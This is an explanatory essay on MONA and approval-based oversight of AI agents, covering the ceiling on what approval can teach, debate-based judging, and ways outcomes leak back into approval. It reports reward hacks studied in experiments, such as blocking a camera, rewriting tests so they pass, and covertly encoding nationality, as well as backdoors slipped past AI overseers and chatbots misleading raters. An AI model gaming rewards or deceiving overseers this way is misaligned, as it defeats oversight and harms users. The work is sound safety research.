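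He thought some opening moves that Go programs have introduced were better examples. A player may see the point of one only after following the game about ten moves further and finding that each natural reply is worse than it looked. But ten moves is a small part of a game of about 200. Filan also noted that later programs have confirmed Move 37 but not all of AlphaGo's other strange moves, so an overseer who rejected every strange move would have avoided some bad ones too.

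In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People could build the accelerator and see whether it works. If they refuse to build it, he said, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase stands for a plan expressed in concepts that only the AI has. An overseer can't judge the plan without knowing what it is about. In the design Byrnes discusses, a learned model of the overseer also evaluates ideas while the agent is thinking, so the agent might never explore this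 one. MONA is less restrictive because the agent can think in any concepts and needs approval only for the step it then takes.

### Producing, recognising and verifying a plan

How low the ceiling is depends on what the overseer can do. If the overseer could have produced the agent's plan itself, approval can reward anything the overseer would have thought of, and the agent mainly adds speed and scale. These can still be valuable, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that they might make new strategies possible.

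People can also recognise good plans that they could not have produced, so approval can reward such plans as long as the overseer can follow them once somebody explains them. Lindner told Filan that he often reads research proposals and finds great ideas he would never have had. He expects that his feedback on each step could train an agent to be a much better researcher than he is, and that feedback from better researchers could improve the agent further.

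The benefit of approval-based oversight depends on how much easier it is to judge an idea than to come up with it. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post expected approval to work as well as the best outcome-based training when good ideas are obvious once stated. When ideas are hard to judge but even harder to come up with, the commenter worried that the agent would learn to flatter its overseer. When judging an idea is harder than coming up with it, the agent contributes nothing, because the overseer is in effect doing the work alone.

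An overseer may also be able to verify a result without understanding how the agent found it. For example, anyone can add up the distances on a delivery route and confirm that it is shorter than the current one. MONA's instantaneous reward can include such a result if the agent produces it and the overseer checks it within a single step. The coding task's reward for passing tests worked this way.

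Verification is much less useful for the steps before the result. Suppose the agent spends 30 steps on calculations nobody understands and presents the route at step 31. The overseer can check the route, but under MONA that check affects only the reward for the last step. When the agent proposed its twelfth calculation, there was no route to check, so the overseer had to judge the calculation by how promising it seemed. The designers could treat all 31 steps as one, but they would then lose MONA's protection within those steps.

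### How far approval can improve on an expert

The proof of Theorem C.4, which guarantees an agent at least as good as the expert whose value function supplies the approval, helps to locate the ceiling. Let $\pi$ be the expert's policy and $V_\pi(s)$ the total measured reward that the expert can expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards. The overseer scores each action by how well the expert would do afterwards, so the agent chooses

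$$a = \arg\max_a \left( r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s')\right]\right)$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. The expression in brackets is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ and the expert then does the rest.

The expert's own choice is one of the available actions, and taking it would give an expected return of exactly $V_\pi(s)$. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so its choice can't be worse than that:

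$$V_\pi(s_1) \le \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma V_\pi(s_2)\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's first action. In words, letting the agent take one step before the expert continues never lowers the expected return. The same is true at $s_2$, so the agent can take the second step as well:

$$V_\pi(s_1) \le \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 V_\pi(s_3)\right] \le \dots \le V_{\text{MONA}}(s_1)$$

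With each substitution, the agent takes one more step, and the expected return does not fall. Once the substitutions reach the end of the task, the agent takes every step and the formula contains only the agent's own expected return, which is therefore at least as high as the expert's.

The agent looks only one step ahead for each improvement, but the gains can add up over a task. If it finds an independent improvement worth 0.1 at each of 50 steps, its undiscounted total is 5 higher than the expert's.

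An agent trained with MONA misses improvements that help only in combination. Suppose an expert can play a familiar opening in a game and expect 5 points, or try an unfamiliar one. After the unfamiliar opening, the expert would retreat and get 2 points, although a bold reply would win 10. The expert's approval for the unfamiliar opening is therefore 2, so the agent plays the familiar one. The agent would play the bold reply if it reached the unfamiliar position, because 10 is more than 2, but MONA gives it no incentive to choose the opening that leads there.

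Multi-step reward hacks have the same structure. If the 10 points were an undeserved reward for tampering, the designers would be glad that the first step scored only 2. The limit therefore blocks both such hacks and discoveries. If the developers then made the trained agent the new expert, the first step would score 10 in the next round, whether it led to a hack or a discovery.

An overseer doesn't have to assume that the expert will finish the task. If the agent describes the bold reply and convinces the overseer, the unfamiliar opening can score 10 straight away. An overseer who can recognise a good plan once it is explained can therefore approve combinations that Theorem C.4 leaves out. But the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, because the score now depends on the overseer's prediction of what the agent will do next, which may be wrong.

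Filan suggested an experiment to test how much an agent can gain from such training. Researchers could take a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, use its value function as the approval signal, and measure how far the trained agent surpasses the program. They could also let the program look a few moves ahead before scoring. Go suits this test because game results show which player is stronger. Lindner agreed that some exceptional moves would be impossible to learn this way, but he thought an agent with a good enough approval signal might still become significantly superhuman.

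### Why not let the overseer act?

A commenter suggested to Farquhar and colleagues that if approval rewards only what the overseer can appreciate, developers might do just as well to let the overseer choose the actions. The commenter described three ways their training could turn out. The agent might learn to pick whatever the overseer would have picked. It might learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing, in which case the overseer would do better alone. Or it might find useful actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

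One of the paper's authors replied that the results looked like the last of these. In both language-model tasks, the agent's true performance rose during MONA training. If the agent and the overseer start as the same model, the agent's score before training is also what the overseer would score by doing the task itself, so any rise means the agent now does better than the overseer would.

The author gave two qualifications. Some of the feedback came from whether the code passed the tests and whether the loan decision was correct, rather than from the AI overseer. In the coding task, only the agent received the instruction to be a bad programmer, so the overseer was stronger at the start.

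These qualifications greatly weaken the answer, because neither task shows an agent learning from approval to make better long plans than its overseer could. The coding agent was deliberately given a poor start, so its improvement doesn't show that it overtook its overseer. The loan agent had a fair start, but its overseer judged only whether the summary revealed the applicant's nationality. The agent could learn to make better decisions from the correct labels, which rewarded the second step directly and required no foresight from anyone.

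The author was willing to bet that a powerful model without special training in coding would surpass its overseer, since it is fairly easy to judge whether a single test is valid and correct. That may be right, and the commenter proposed testing it directly by letting the overseer act, see the results and undo its mistakes, then comparing its performance with the trained agent's. Even if the two performed equally well, the agent might be worth having because it is faster.

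### Explanations, smaller steps and longer study

Having the agent explain its steps is the most direct way to extend what an overseer can understand. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that no AI starts with a concept like plasma flux resonances. The concept is either nonsense, which the overseer should reject, or something the AI built from other concepts that are hopefully easier to understand. The commenter proposed rewarding the AI when a simulated person understands its explanation well enough to rerun the experiments. This standard is demanding and good, because someone who only feels convinced usually can't rerun an experiment.

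Most explanations only have to convince the overseer. The overseer scores each step together with its explanation, so training reinforces whatever raises the combined score. Suppose a good but difficult step with an honest explanation leaves the overseer half convinced and scores 6, while a worse step with a simple, false explanation scores 8. Training will favour the worse step and its false explanation, which is a single-step reward hack.

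Experiments with one-sided arguments suggest this danger is real. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI models answered programming and logic problems and then defended their answers to a weaker model. The defence made the weaker model more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Hearing a single AI expert argue for one of two answers did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that could easily be chance.

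Designers can also ask the agent to reach its conclusion in smaller steps. One commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post suggested telling human raters to give a higher score to a longer series of steps that each make sense than to a correct leap they can't follow. This suits a calculation, which the agent can write out line by line. It helps less when a step's value depends on what comes later. The unfamiliar opening is already a single move, and dividing it wouldn't reveal the bold reply.

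Studying a plan for longer before approving it is more promising in cases like Christiano's accelerator. His dilemma depends on the argument staying inscrutable, but physicists who can't follow it in an afternoon might be able to after a year. They could run their own experiments on the underlying physics, as long as they don't build the agent's design and score it by the result. Farquhar and colleagues note that this much effort is possible during training even when it would be impractical once the agent is deployed.

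If a team of ten spends one 40-hour week studying each step, judging 1,000 steps takes 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of work for one person. Developers would probably have the team judge only a sample of steps and use a learned model to judge the rest. That model would be least reliable on steps unlike any in the sample, and the steps that need long study are likely to be among them.

### Debate and the gap between judge and agent

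Debate is meant to make explanations safer by adding an opponent. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides which is right. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws.

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post described how debate between AIs could supply approval for single steps. Two AI debaters argue over which of two possible next steps is better, and a person chooses. One debater might point out that a step only rephrases something the agent wrote long before, or that an irrelevant remark could be a hidden code. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and its scores are used as approval for the agent's steps. The commenter accepted that a capable enough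 AI might confuse the person completely, but thought this would be harder with a single step than with the final result of a task lasting weeks.

Researchers have begun to measure how large a gap such judges can handle. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set AI overseers against AI opponents in four games, including debate. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time. In debates over commonly misunderstood questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning the judge over. This suggests, encouragingly, that progress in AI can improve judges without making debaters harder to resist.

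The size of the gap between overseer and system still matters. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the system is 400 points above the first overseer, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses. They calculated this from lines fitted to their results, rather than measuring it directly, and allowed for intermediate overseers. They also warn that their simple form of debate assumes the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

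Elasky and colleagues tested a version closer to approval, in which a judge labels a stronger model's answer as correct or incorrect. A critic, which is another copy of the stronger model, can agree or disagree with the answer. The researchers compared this with a one-sided defence of the answer, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
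|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the two small differences could have been due to chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present, accepting its objection on its word. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that one critique gave most of the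 benefit and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Where debate helped, judges accepted a share of wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower than with a one-sided defence, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. In an approval scheme, accepting wrong answers teaches the agent bad steps, and rejecting right answers produces the ceiling. Debate therefore made the judge safer without making it much more willing to accept good work.

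Carro and colleagues give the best evidence that debate can help people. They ran experiments with 507 participants and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's votes and weighted them. Even with these gains, an overseer who is wrong about two times in five is a poor source of approval for a long task.

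Debate had inconsistent effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges to a panel didn't significantly improve its accuracy. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

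The debaters in these experiments had no training against their judges, whereas an agent under approval-based oversight would have a great deal, so its arguments would tend to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe two studies of training with debate from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that it improved mathematical reasoning but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

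All of these experiments use questions with a known right answer, so that researchers can tell when the judge is wrong. Deciding how much a step will help a months-long project is a different task, so success on these questions is only weak evidence that a judge can do it.

### When people can check what they can't follow

In mathematics, a checker can almost completely replace the overseer's understanding. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference in a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, could not certify all of it. Hales and his colleagues completed a machine-checked version in 2014.

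An agent could earn a reward in the same way for a proof that no mathematician understands. The overseer would need to understand what the theorem states and trust the proof checker. Under MONA, the instantaneous reward can cover a proof that the agent submits in one step. Over a longer project, the agent might first prove hundreds of intermediate results. The checker can confirm that each result is true, but not whether it will be useful. The overseer still has to judge that in advance, so the overseer's understanding again limits how well the agent can choose which results to prove.

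Most long plans don't even have a checker to help the overseer. A checker for a business strategy would need an exact statement of success that covers everything the company wants and everything it wants to avoid. It would also have to work before anyone carried out the strategy, even though the strategy's success depends on customers, competitors and future events. Waiting for the results would show whether the strategy worked, but training on them would be outcome-based training.

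One commenter on Byrnes's post wondered whether the most gifted people choose mathematics over philosophy and long-range strategy because mathematical work is easier for others to judge. Another replied that strategy isn't hard to verify, since a plan either achieves its goals or doesn't, and people can test plans in tabletop exercises. These exercises can expose some bad plans before anyone acts on them. However, the players decide what happens, so an exercise is a poor test of a plan that depends on something they don't understand.

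Software falls between these cases, because people can run a program but their tests cover only part of what it does. In another game that Engels and colleagues studied, a model adds a backdoor, a hidden flaw that it can trigger later, to a working program. The program must still pass its original tests, so those tests alone would not catch the backdoor, and an AI overseer then reads the code. Even against the weakest overseers, the strongest attackers succeeded in not much more than half of their attempts. More capable attackers produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot. The backdoors in this game were simpler than real ones, and many would have been obvious to a person.

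An overseer may also be unable to see a plan's methods when the plan delegates the work. Filan imagined an agent that proposes setting up an optimizer, such as a computer program or a company, to pursue a goal. The overseer correctly predicts that the optimizer will achieve the goal and approves the plan, but can't see that the optimizer will use harmful means. Forbidding the agent to create optimizers wouldn't be easy, because so many things count as one. Filan suggested that even talking to a friend is a way of creating an optimizer.

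Lindner replied that such an overseer has already made its approval depend on the outcome, by deciding in advance that anything that achieves the stated goal is good. The overseer in Filan's example foresees the payoff but not the method, which Lindner thought would be rare outside cases like prediction markets. This becomes more likely, however, when developers try to raise the limit on an agent's performance by asking overseers to trust plans based on their expected results.

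## How outcomes find their way back into approval

When overseers approve a plan because they expect good results, their score depends on the outcomes they predict. If they wait to see the results before scoring, the score depends on outcomes more directly. Farquhar and colleagues rule out waiting because their proof that MONA gives no incentive to set up later hacks assumes that later events don't affect the present score.

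In the grid task Camera Dropbox, an agent can block a camera to get credit for a second box. Suppose the overseer scores the agent's first move only after the episode ends. Episodes that begin with a box moving toward the camera finish with a higher reward, so an overseer who sees the reward, but not how the agent got it, will score that move highly. The training code still treats the move as a complete task and passes nothing back from later steps. But the overseer's score already reflects the final reward, so the agent learns to block the camera.

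Forecasts can have a similar effect. Filan imagined an AI that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer foresees feeling woozy and giving a thumbs-up, and so gives a thumbs-up now. Training then favours slightly more toxic chemicals. Lindner agreed that the outcome reward was leaking into the approval, but thought a simulator would still be safer than waiting for real results. He reasoned that someone who watches a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and approving of it should be more suspicious than someone who has already taken it.

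### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the score, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They expect that, if training works perfectly, making the score depend more on outcomes will raise observed rewards and reduce safety.

| How the overseer scores a step | Multi-step hacks that training can still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well the overseer could finish the task after this step | Those whose early steps would seem to help the overseer's own plan |
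| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Those whose early steps look useful to the overseer |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a market | Those whose reward the predictor foresees without reporting the trick |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | Those that the overseer might complete without realising |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Any that work in the simulator |
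| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the result | Any that outcome-based training would find |

The first three methods use forecasts, and the main MONA experiments used the second. The other three include the measured reward in the score, but they differ in who acts after the agent's step and where.

When the overseer finishes the task, the agent gets no credit for preparing a hack that the overseer is very unlikely to carry out. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera brings no benefit if the overseer then takes over and pushes in only one box. But the overseer might expect the episode to end once the job is done, see that it is still running, and push in the second box. The blocking then earns a high score even though the overseer meant no harm. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent that can nudge the overseer toward such actions has an incentive to do so.

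When the agent finishes the task in a simulator, training can't reward hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out, such as a fault in a real payment system. Farquhar and colleagues think finishing the task in a simulator loses most of MONA's benefit, and that developers could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

When the agent finishes the task in reality, nothing of MONA is left. Suppose the overseer observes all the later rewards and sets the approval equal to their discounted sum. The score for step $i$ is then

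$$r^I_i + r^A_i = r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j$$

This is the return that outcome-based training already uses to reinforce the step. Training on one step at a time makes no difference, because the score for that step includes the scores for all the others.

### The loan task with a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which a frozen AI model, one that training never changes, finishes the task in place of the overseer. They used the loan task, where nationality always predicts the correct answer but the agent's summary must not mention it. The frozen model read each summary and made a loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

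The reward hack returned in this set-up, even though the agent's later self had no part in the score and the agent gained nothing by coordinating with it. The agent had learned from one step at a time, yet its loan decisions still changed when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The agent had an incentive to influence whichever model produced its score. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

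A separate analysis helps to explain why freezing the second model was not enough. The researchers took summaries written by outcome-trained agents and compared the agents' own loan decisions with those of a frozen model. They calculated how much of the reward depended on the agent making the decision itself:

$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

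This was about 50% for MONA agents with ordinary approval, because they wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them. For outcome-trained agents, it began low and rose to a similar level. These agents first found a hack that worked on an untrained reader, and later found one that required a trained partner. Freezing the reader prevents only the second hack.

The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that one-step training is enough for safety. It is weaker evidence of how often such hacks would appear in longer tasks, since the agent only had to convey which of two nationalities an applicant had. Discussing this task with Filan, Lindner said that a single bit of information is much more likely to get through by accident than a complex message. The hack also depended on a faulty reward. If the correct answers had been unrelated to nationality, conveying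 it would not have improved the frozen model's decisions.

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post had thought of a similar scheme before joining the MONA project. A trusted weaker model would take over after each of the stronger model's steps, and the final reward would determine that step's score. The commenter liked the connection to real results but worried that the stronger model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a hack. Another commenter thought the weaker model would need to reject bad subgoals very reliably. The frozen model in the loan task did not have to accept a subgoal, only respond to what it read.

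### Heath's test of learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) adapts the grid task so that researchers can easily swap one kind of approval for another. The options are perfect approval, perfect approval with added noise, deliberately misspecified approval, and approval from a learned model with or without calibration. Calibration adjusts the model's probabilities to match actual frequencies more closely.

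The learned approval comes from two simple classifiers trained on moves sampled from earlier episodes. One estimates the probability that a move leads to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it leads to a hack. A move's score is the first probability minus the second, so a move with a 60% chance of intended behaviour and a 10% chance of a hack would score 0.5.

| Training method | Episodes with a hack | Episodes with intended behaviour | Training steps |
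|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based training | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from results the MONA team had released, so they confirm what those files contain but are not an independent full-scale replication. The third row is new. Heath observed no return to strong reward hacking with any learned approval, but the agents mostly failed at the task.

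The best learned run had about 1/650 as much training as the original experiments. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. The zero hacking rate could therefore mean that MONA prevented hacking or that the approval signal was too weak for the agent to learn anything. Most settings had only one run, and Heath discloses that language models helped write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. The paper is a single-author preprint on a toy task, so it gives little reason to change one's mind in either direction.

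The design also leaves out the most worrying kind of leak, which occurs when the developer can't recognise hacks. Training a classifier to recognise moves that lead to hacks requires knowing which past episodes were hacks. The learned approval then subtracts points for those moves. Without that knowledge, the developer would have only the measured reward to learn from, which rises when the agent blocks the camera. Heath leaves for later work the methods in which the overseer or the agent finishes the task in a simulator.

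### Leaks between rounds of training

An overseer can score every step before seeing its results and still learn from those results afterwards. Suppose an agent that repairs software proposes rewriting some of the tests on Monday, and the overseer gives this a low score because the purpose is unclear. By Friday, the overseer has seen 20 tasks with rewritten tests end with every test passing, and starts to score such rewrites higher.

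In this example, no step's score depended on that step's results. The diagram behind the MONA theorem remains correct for each task on its own. Over the week, however, training has come to favour rewriting tests because doing so led to good measured results.

Developers can cause the same leak much faster by retraining a model of the overseer's approval. They might review finished tasks, label the steps that preceded success as good, and train the model on these labels. A person has to form some belief about why rewriting tests helps before scoring it higher, but the retrained model may learn a pattern that nobody has noticed and reward a hack that no one judged useful.

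Automatic step scores for mathematical reasoning are deliberately based on outcomes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues a partial solution many times. The latest step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This score estimates the value function of the model writing the continuations, so the method closely resembles the loan task with a frozen model. The survey also describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from final results and keeps updating its reward model on the agent's own attempts.

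Such scores can differ considerably from a judgement of the step itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong step gets credit if the model later corrects itself, while a right step is penalized for a later mistake. The paper's method corrects some of these labels by combining them with the trained model's own confidence.

A developer can't tell from the name "process reward model" which kind of score the model provides. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for a model that judges whether each step is correct, but notes that other researchers use it for one that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

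*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a less obvious case. A judge model reads a complete solution, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. During training, the judge earns reward only for that prediction, and nobody checks its step marks. Developers then use those marks as step scores. The judge can mark a new solution without seeing its final result, but training has selected ways of reasoning about steps that help predict final results.

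Farquhar and colleagues rule out step rewards that developers reverse-engineer from outcomes. For a mathematics problem with a reliable answer, breaking this rule may do little harm, because reaching the answer is most of what the designers want. The danger is greater in long tasks where the agent can influence the measurement. A step that disables a sensor would score well under Math-Shepherd's method if most continuations from it got a high reward.

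Results can also affect the final agent when no score depends on them. Developers often train several agents and keep the one that performs best. Suppose each training run has a 5% chance of producing an agent that hacks, and hacking agents always get the highest observed return. The chance of keeping a hacking agent from $k$ runs is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This probability is 5% for one run, about 14% for three and about 64% for 20. Developers apply the same kind of pressure when they compare agents' results to choose between overseers or sets of scoring instructions. This pressure is much weaker than that of outcome-based training, because it can only select from behaviours that some run has already produced.

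Farquhar and colleagues made a small selection of this kind when reporting the experiment in which MONA removed camera blocking from a trained network. Of three runs, they show the one with the highest observed reward. They report that all three behaved similarly, so the choice probably didn't affect their conclusion. But a developer who uses observed reward to choose which agent to deploy lets outcomes influence the result, even if the training was strictly myopic.

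### When the judge learns from success

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post proposed a method that would let outcomes influence approval by design. A trusted but weaker model would make the decisions, with advice from a stronger model. Training would reward the stronger model only when the weaker one approved of its advice, but the weaker model could keep learning which ideas work.

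One critic replied that this last feature was close to fatal. If training rewards the weaker model for completing tasks, and the stronger model's advice is usually better, the weaker model will learn to accept the advice every time and will no longer limit what the stronger model can do. If developers don't train the weaker model, it remains a limit, but the critic suspected that this would sacrifice much of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

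The original commenter objected that a judge who accepts everything gives the stronger model nothing to learn from. All advice would get the top score, so the stronger model might produce impressive nonsense. The final reward could influence the stronger model only through the weaker model's prediction of that reward, mixed with the weaker model's own values.

This is a fair objection to a judge who accepts everything, but a judge trained on success will do better by accepting advice that leads to reward and rejecting nonsense. As another commenter pointed out, the stronger model would then probably propose whatever gets the most reward, and the weaker one would carry it out. The original commenter agreed that this would happen if the weaker model became extremely capable and cared only about reward, but hoped that a small amount of training would improve its judgement without replacing its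 values.

In the commenter's terms, MONA is the special case in which the judge receives no such training. The other commenter thought a lightly trained judge would be only slightly safer than a heavily trained one, unless there was a better reason to trust it. Light training slows the influence of outcomes on approval, but it doesn't give the judge a way to tell deserved successes from undeserved ones.

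### How repeated updates become outcome optimization

The theorem about learning from an expert's value function can show where such updating leads. Let $\pi_n$ be the agent's policy in round $n$. Suppose the developers measure the returns that this policy gets and set the next round's approval to match:

$$r^A_n(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\pi_n}(s')\right]$$

Here $V_{\pi_n}$ is the current policy's value function. One-step training then produces a new policy, $\pi_{n+1}$, which takes the step that would be best if $\pi_n$ chose every later step.

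Farquhar and colleagues prove that one such round can't lower the expected return. Repeating the round is policy iteration, a standard method for finding the policy with the highest return. If the new policy is no better than the old one in any situation, no single change of action would improve the old policy, which means it is already optimal. Otherwise, the return rises in at least one situation and falls in none, so the process can never come back to an earlier policy. A finite problem has only finitely many policies, so the process must eventually reach an optimal one.

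Each round of one-step training carries later rewards back through the approval by at least one step, so the short horizon loses its effect over repeated rounds. After $n$ rounds, the agent does at least as well as one that plans perfectly for $n$ steps and then hands over to the original policy. In a 50-step task such as Camera Dropbox, 50 rounds are therefore enough to reach the best possible observed return, which includes the reward for blocking the camera.

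These results assume that developers measure the return of every action in every situation exactly. Real training covers only some situations and uses neural networks to estimate the rest, so it may converge more slowly or not at all, but it still pushes toward higher observed return.

Partial updating can have the same effect. In the two-action example, the overseer correctly gives the honest action an approval of 1 but sees no use in tampering and gives it 0. The observed returns are 1 and 2. Suppose that after each round the overseer moves each approval score 10% of the way toward the observed return. The honest action stays at 1, while the approval for tampering after $n$ rounds is

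$$2\left(1 - 0.9^n\right)$$

This is 0.94 after six rounds and 1.04 after seven, so one-step training favours tampering from the seventh round on. If the overseer moves only 1% of the way each time, the switch happens at round 69. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how quickly real overseers change their minds.

Small updates give little protection against large undeserved rewards. If tampering returned 20 instead of 2, a single 10% update would raise its approval from 0 to 2 and put it ahead.

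The agent must also try tampering before anyone can observe the return from it. Until approval for tampering overtakes approval for honesty, training discourages tampering, so the agent tampers only when it explores. If it tampers in one task out of 100 and the overseer needs seven observations before approval shifts, the shift takes about 700 tasks on average. A hack that requires three steps, each with an independent 1% chance, would appear in only one task in a million. Approval may therefore come to favor long hacks very slowly or not at all. But developers make this shift more likely if they encourage exploration or train on millions of tasks.

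The overseer in this example also knows only the measured return. An overseer who found out why the tampering worked would leave the tampering's score at 0.

### The case for hindsight

An overseer who never learns from results, however, can't correct a score that is too low. If the action scored 0 were an excellent strategy worth 2 instead of tampering, that overseer would keep training the agent to avoid it. An overseer who updated by 10% per round would correct the mistake at round seven, the same round in which they would have allowed the tampering.

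In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that foresight can itself cause misalignment. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people or models of people rate a chatbot's responses. Raters usually have to predict how useful a response will be, and the chatbot can influence that prediction, so training may teach it to create false hopes.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing, which has a utility of 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest set is 8K. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, a customer who is 95% convinced expects

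$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$$

The real utility is −1. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth before the purchase, but a lower one after the customer has discovered the resolution.

Liang and colleagues propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give a rating, so that nobody has to experience a real one. A separate simulation predicts what the user would do and what would follow. Because the outcome is based on facts about the product rather than the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading the rater about the product. They argue that this holds even when the simulation makes mistakes, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect those mistakes.

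In their shopping task, language models trained on immediate ratings made simulated customers more satisfied, while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Models trained with simulated hindsight improved on both measures. They then tested the models on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction out of 5 straight after deciding and again after learning whether a purchase met their needs.

| Result | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
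|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, with a maximum of 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is a serious challenge to MONA's rule against observing consequences. Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training from human feedback is already a kind of MONA, because developers optimise one response at a time. The people in the study were almost equally satisfied with the chatbots at first, so their early ratings could not have shown which one was misleading them.

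Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering or misleading a user is a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They cite the loan task as an example of the multi-step hacking that hindsight can produce. They would rather keep approval based on foresight and use other methods, such as stronger overseers, against single-step hacks.

The two experiments are compatible. In the shop, the chatbot couldn't change a television's resolution, and the hindsight information correctly showed whether the customer's requirement was met. In the loan task, the measured result was unfair, and the agent's summary could influence it. Hindsight helps when the results show what the designers care about and the agent can't tamper with them. Agents on long tasks often produce the files, tests and reports that people use to judge the results. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage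 processes will need a more adaptive simulation than the one they tested.

### Letting in some results

Overseers can avoid many simple mistakes if they see what happens immediately after an action, as Shah recommended for agents that use computers. MONA's theorem already allows for an agent's incentive to control the state its action directly affects, so showing that state to the overseer does not train the agent to plan further ahead. However, the agent gains from making the next screen look good, and an overseer who sees only that screen learns nothing about benefits that appear later.

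The safeguard also weakens over many rounds. Suppose the overseer learns that a certain screen often leads to a high reward and begins to approve of actions that reach it. In the next round, the overseer begins to approve of actions that reach the screen before that one. The final reward can therefore influence approval of earlier and earlier actions, one screen further back each round, even though the overseer never sees more than the next screen when scoring an action.

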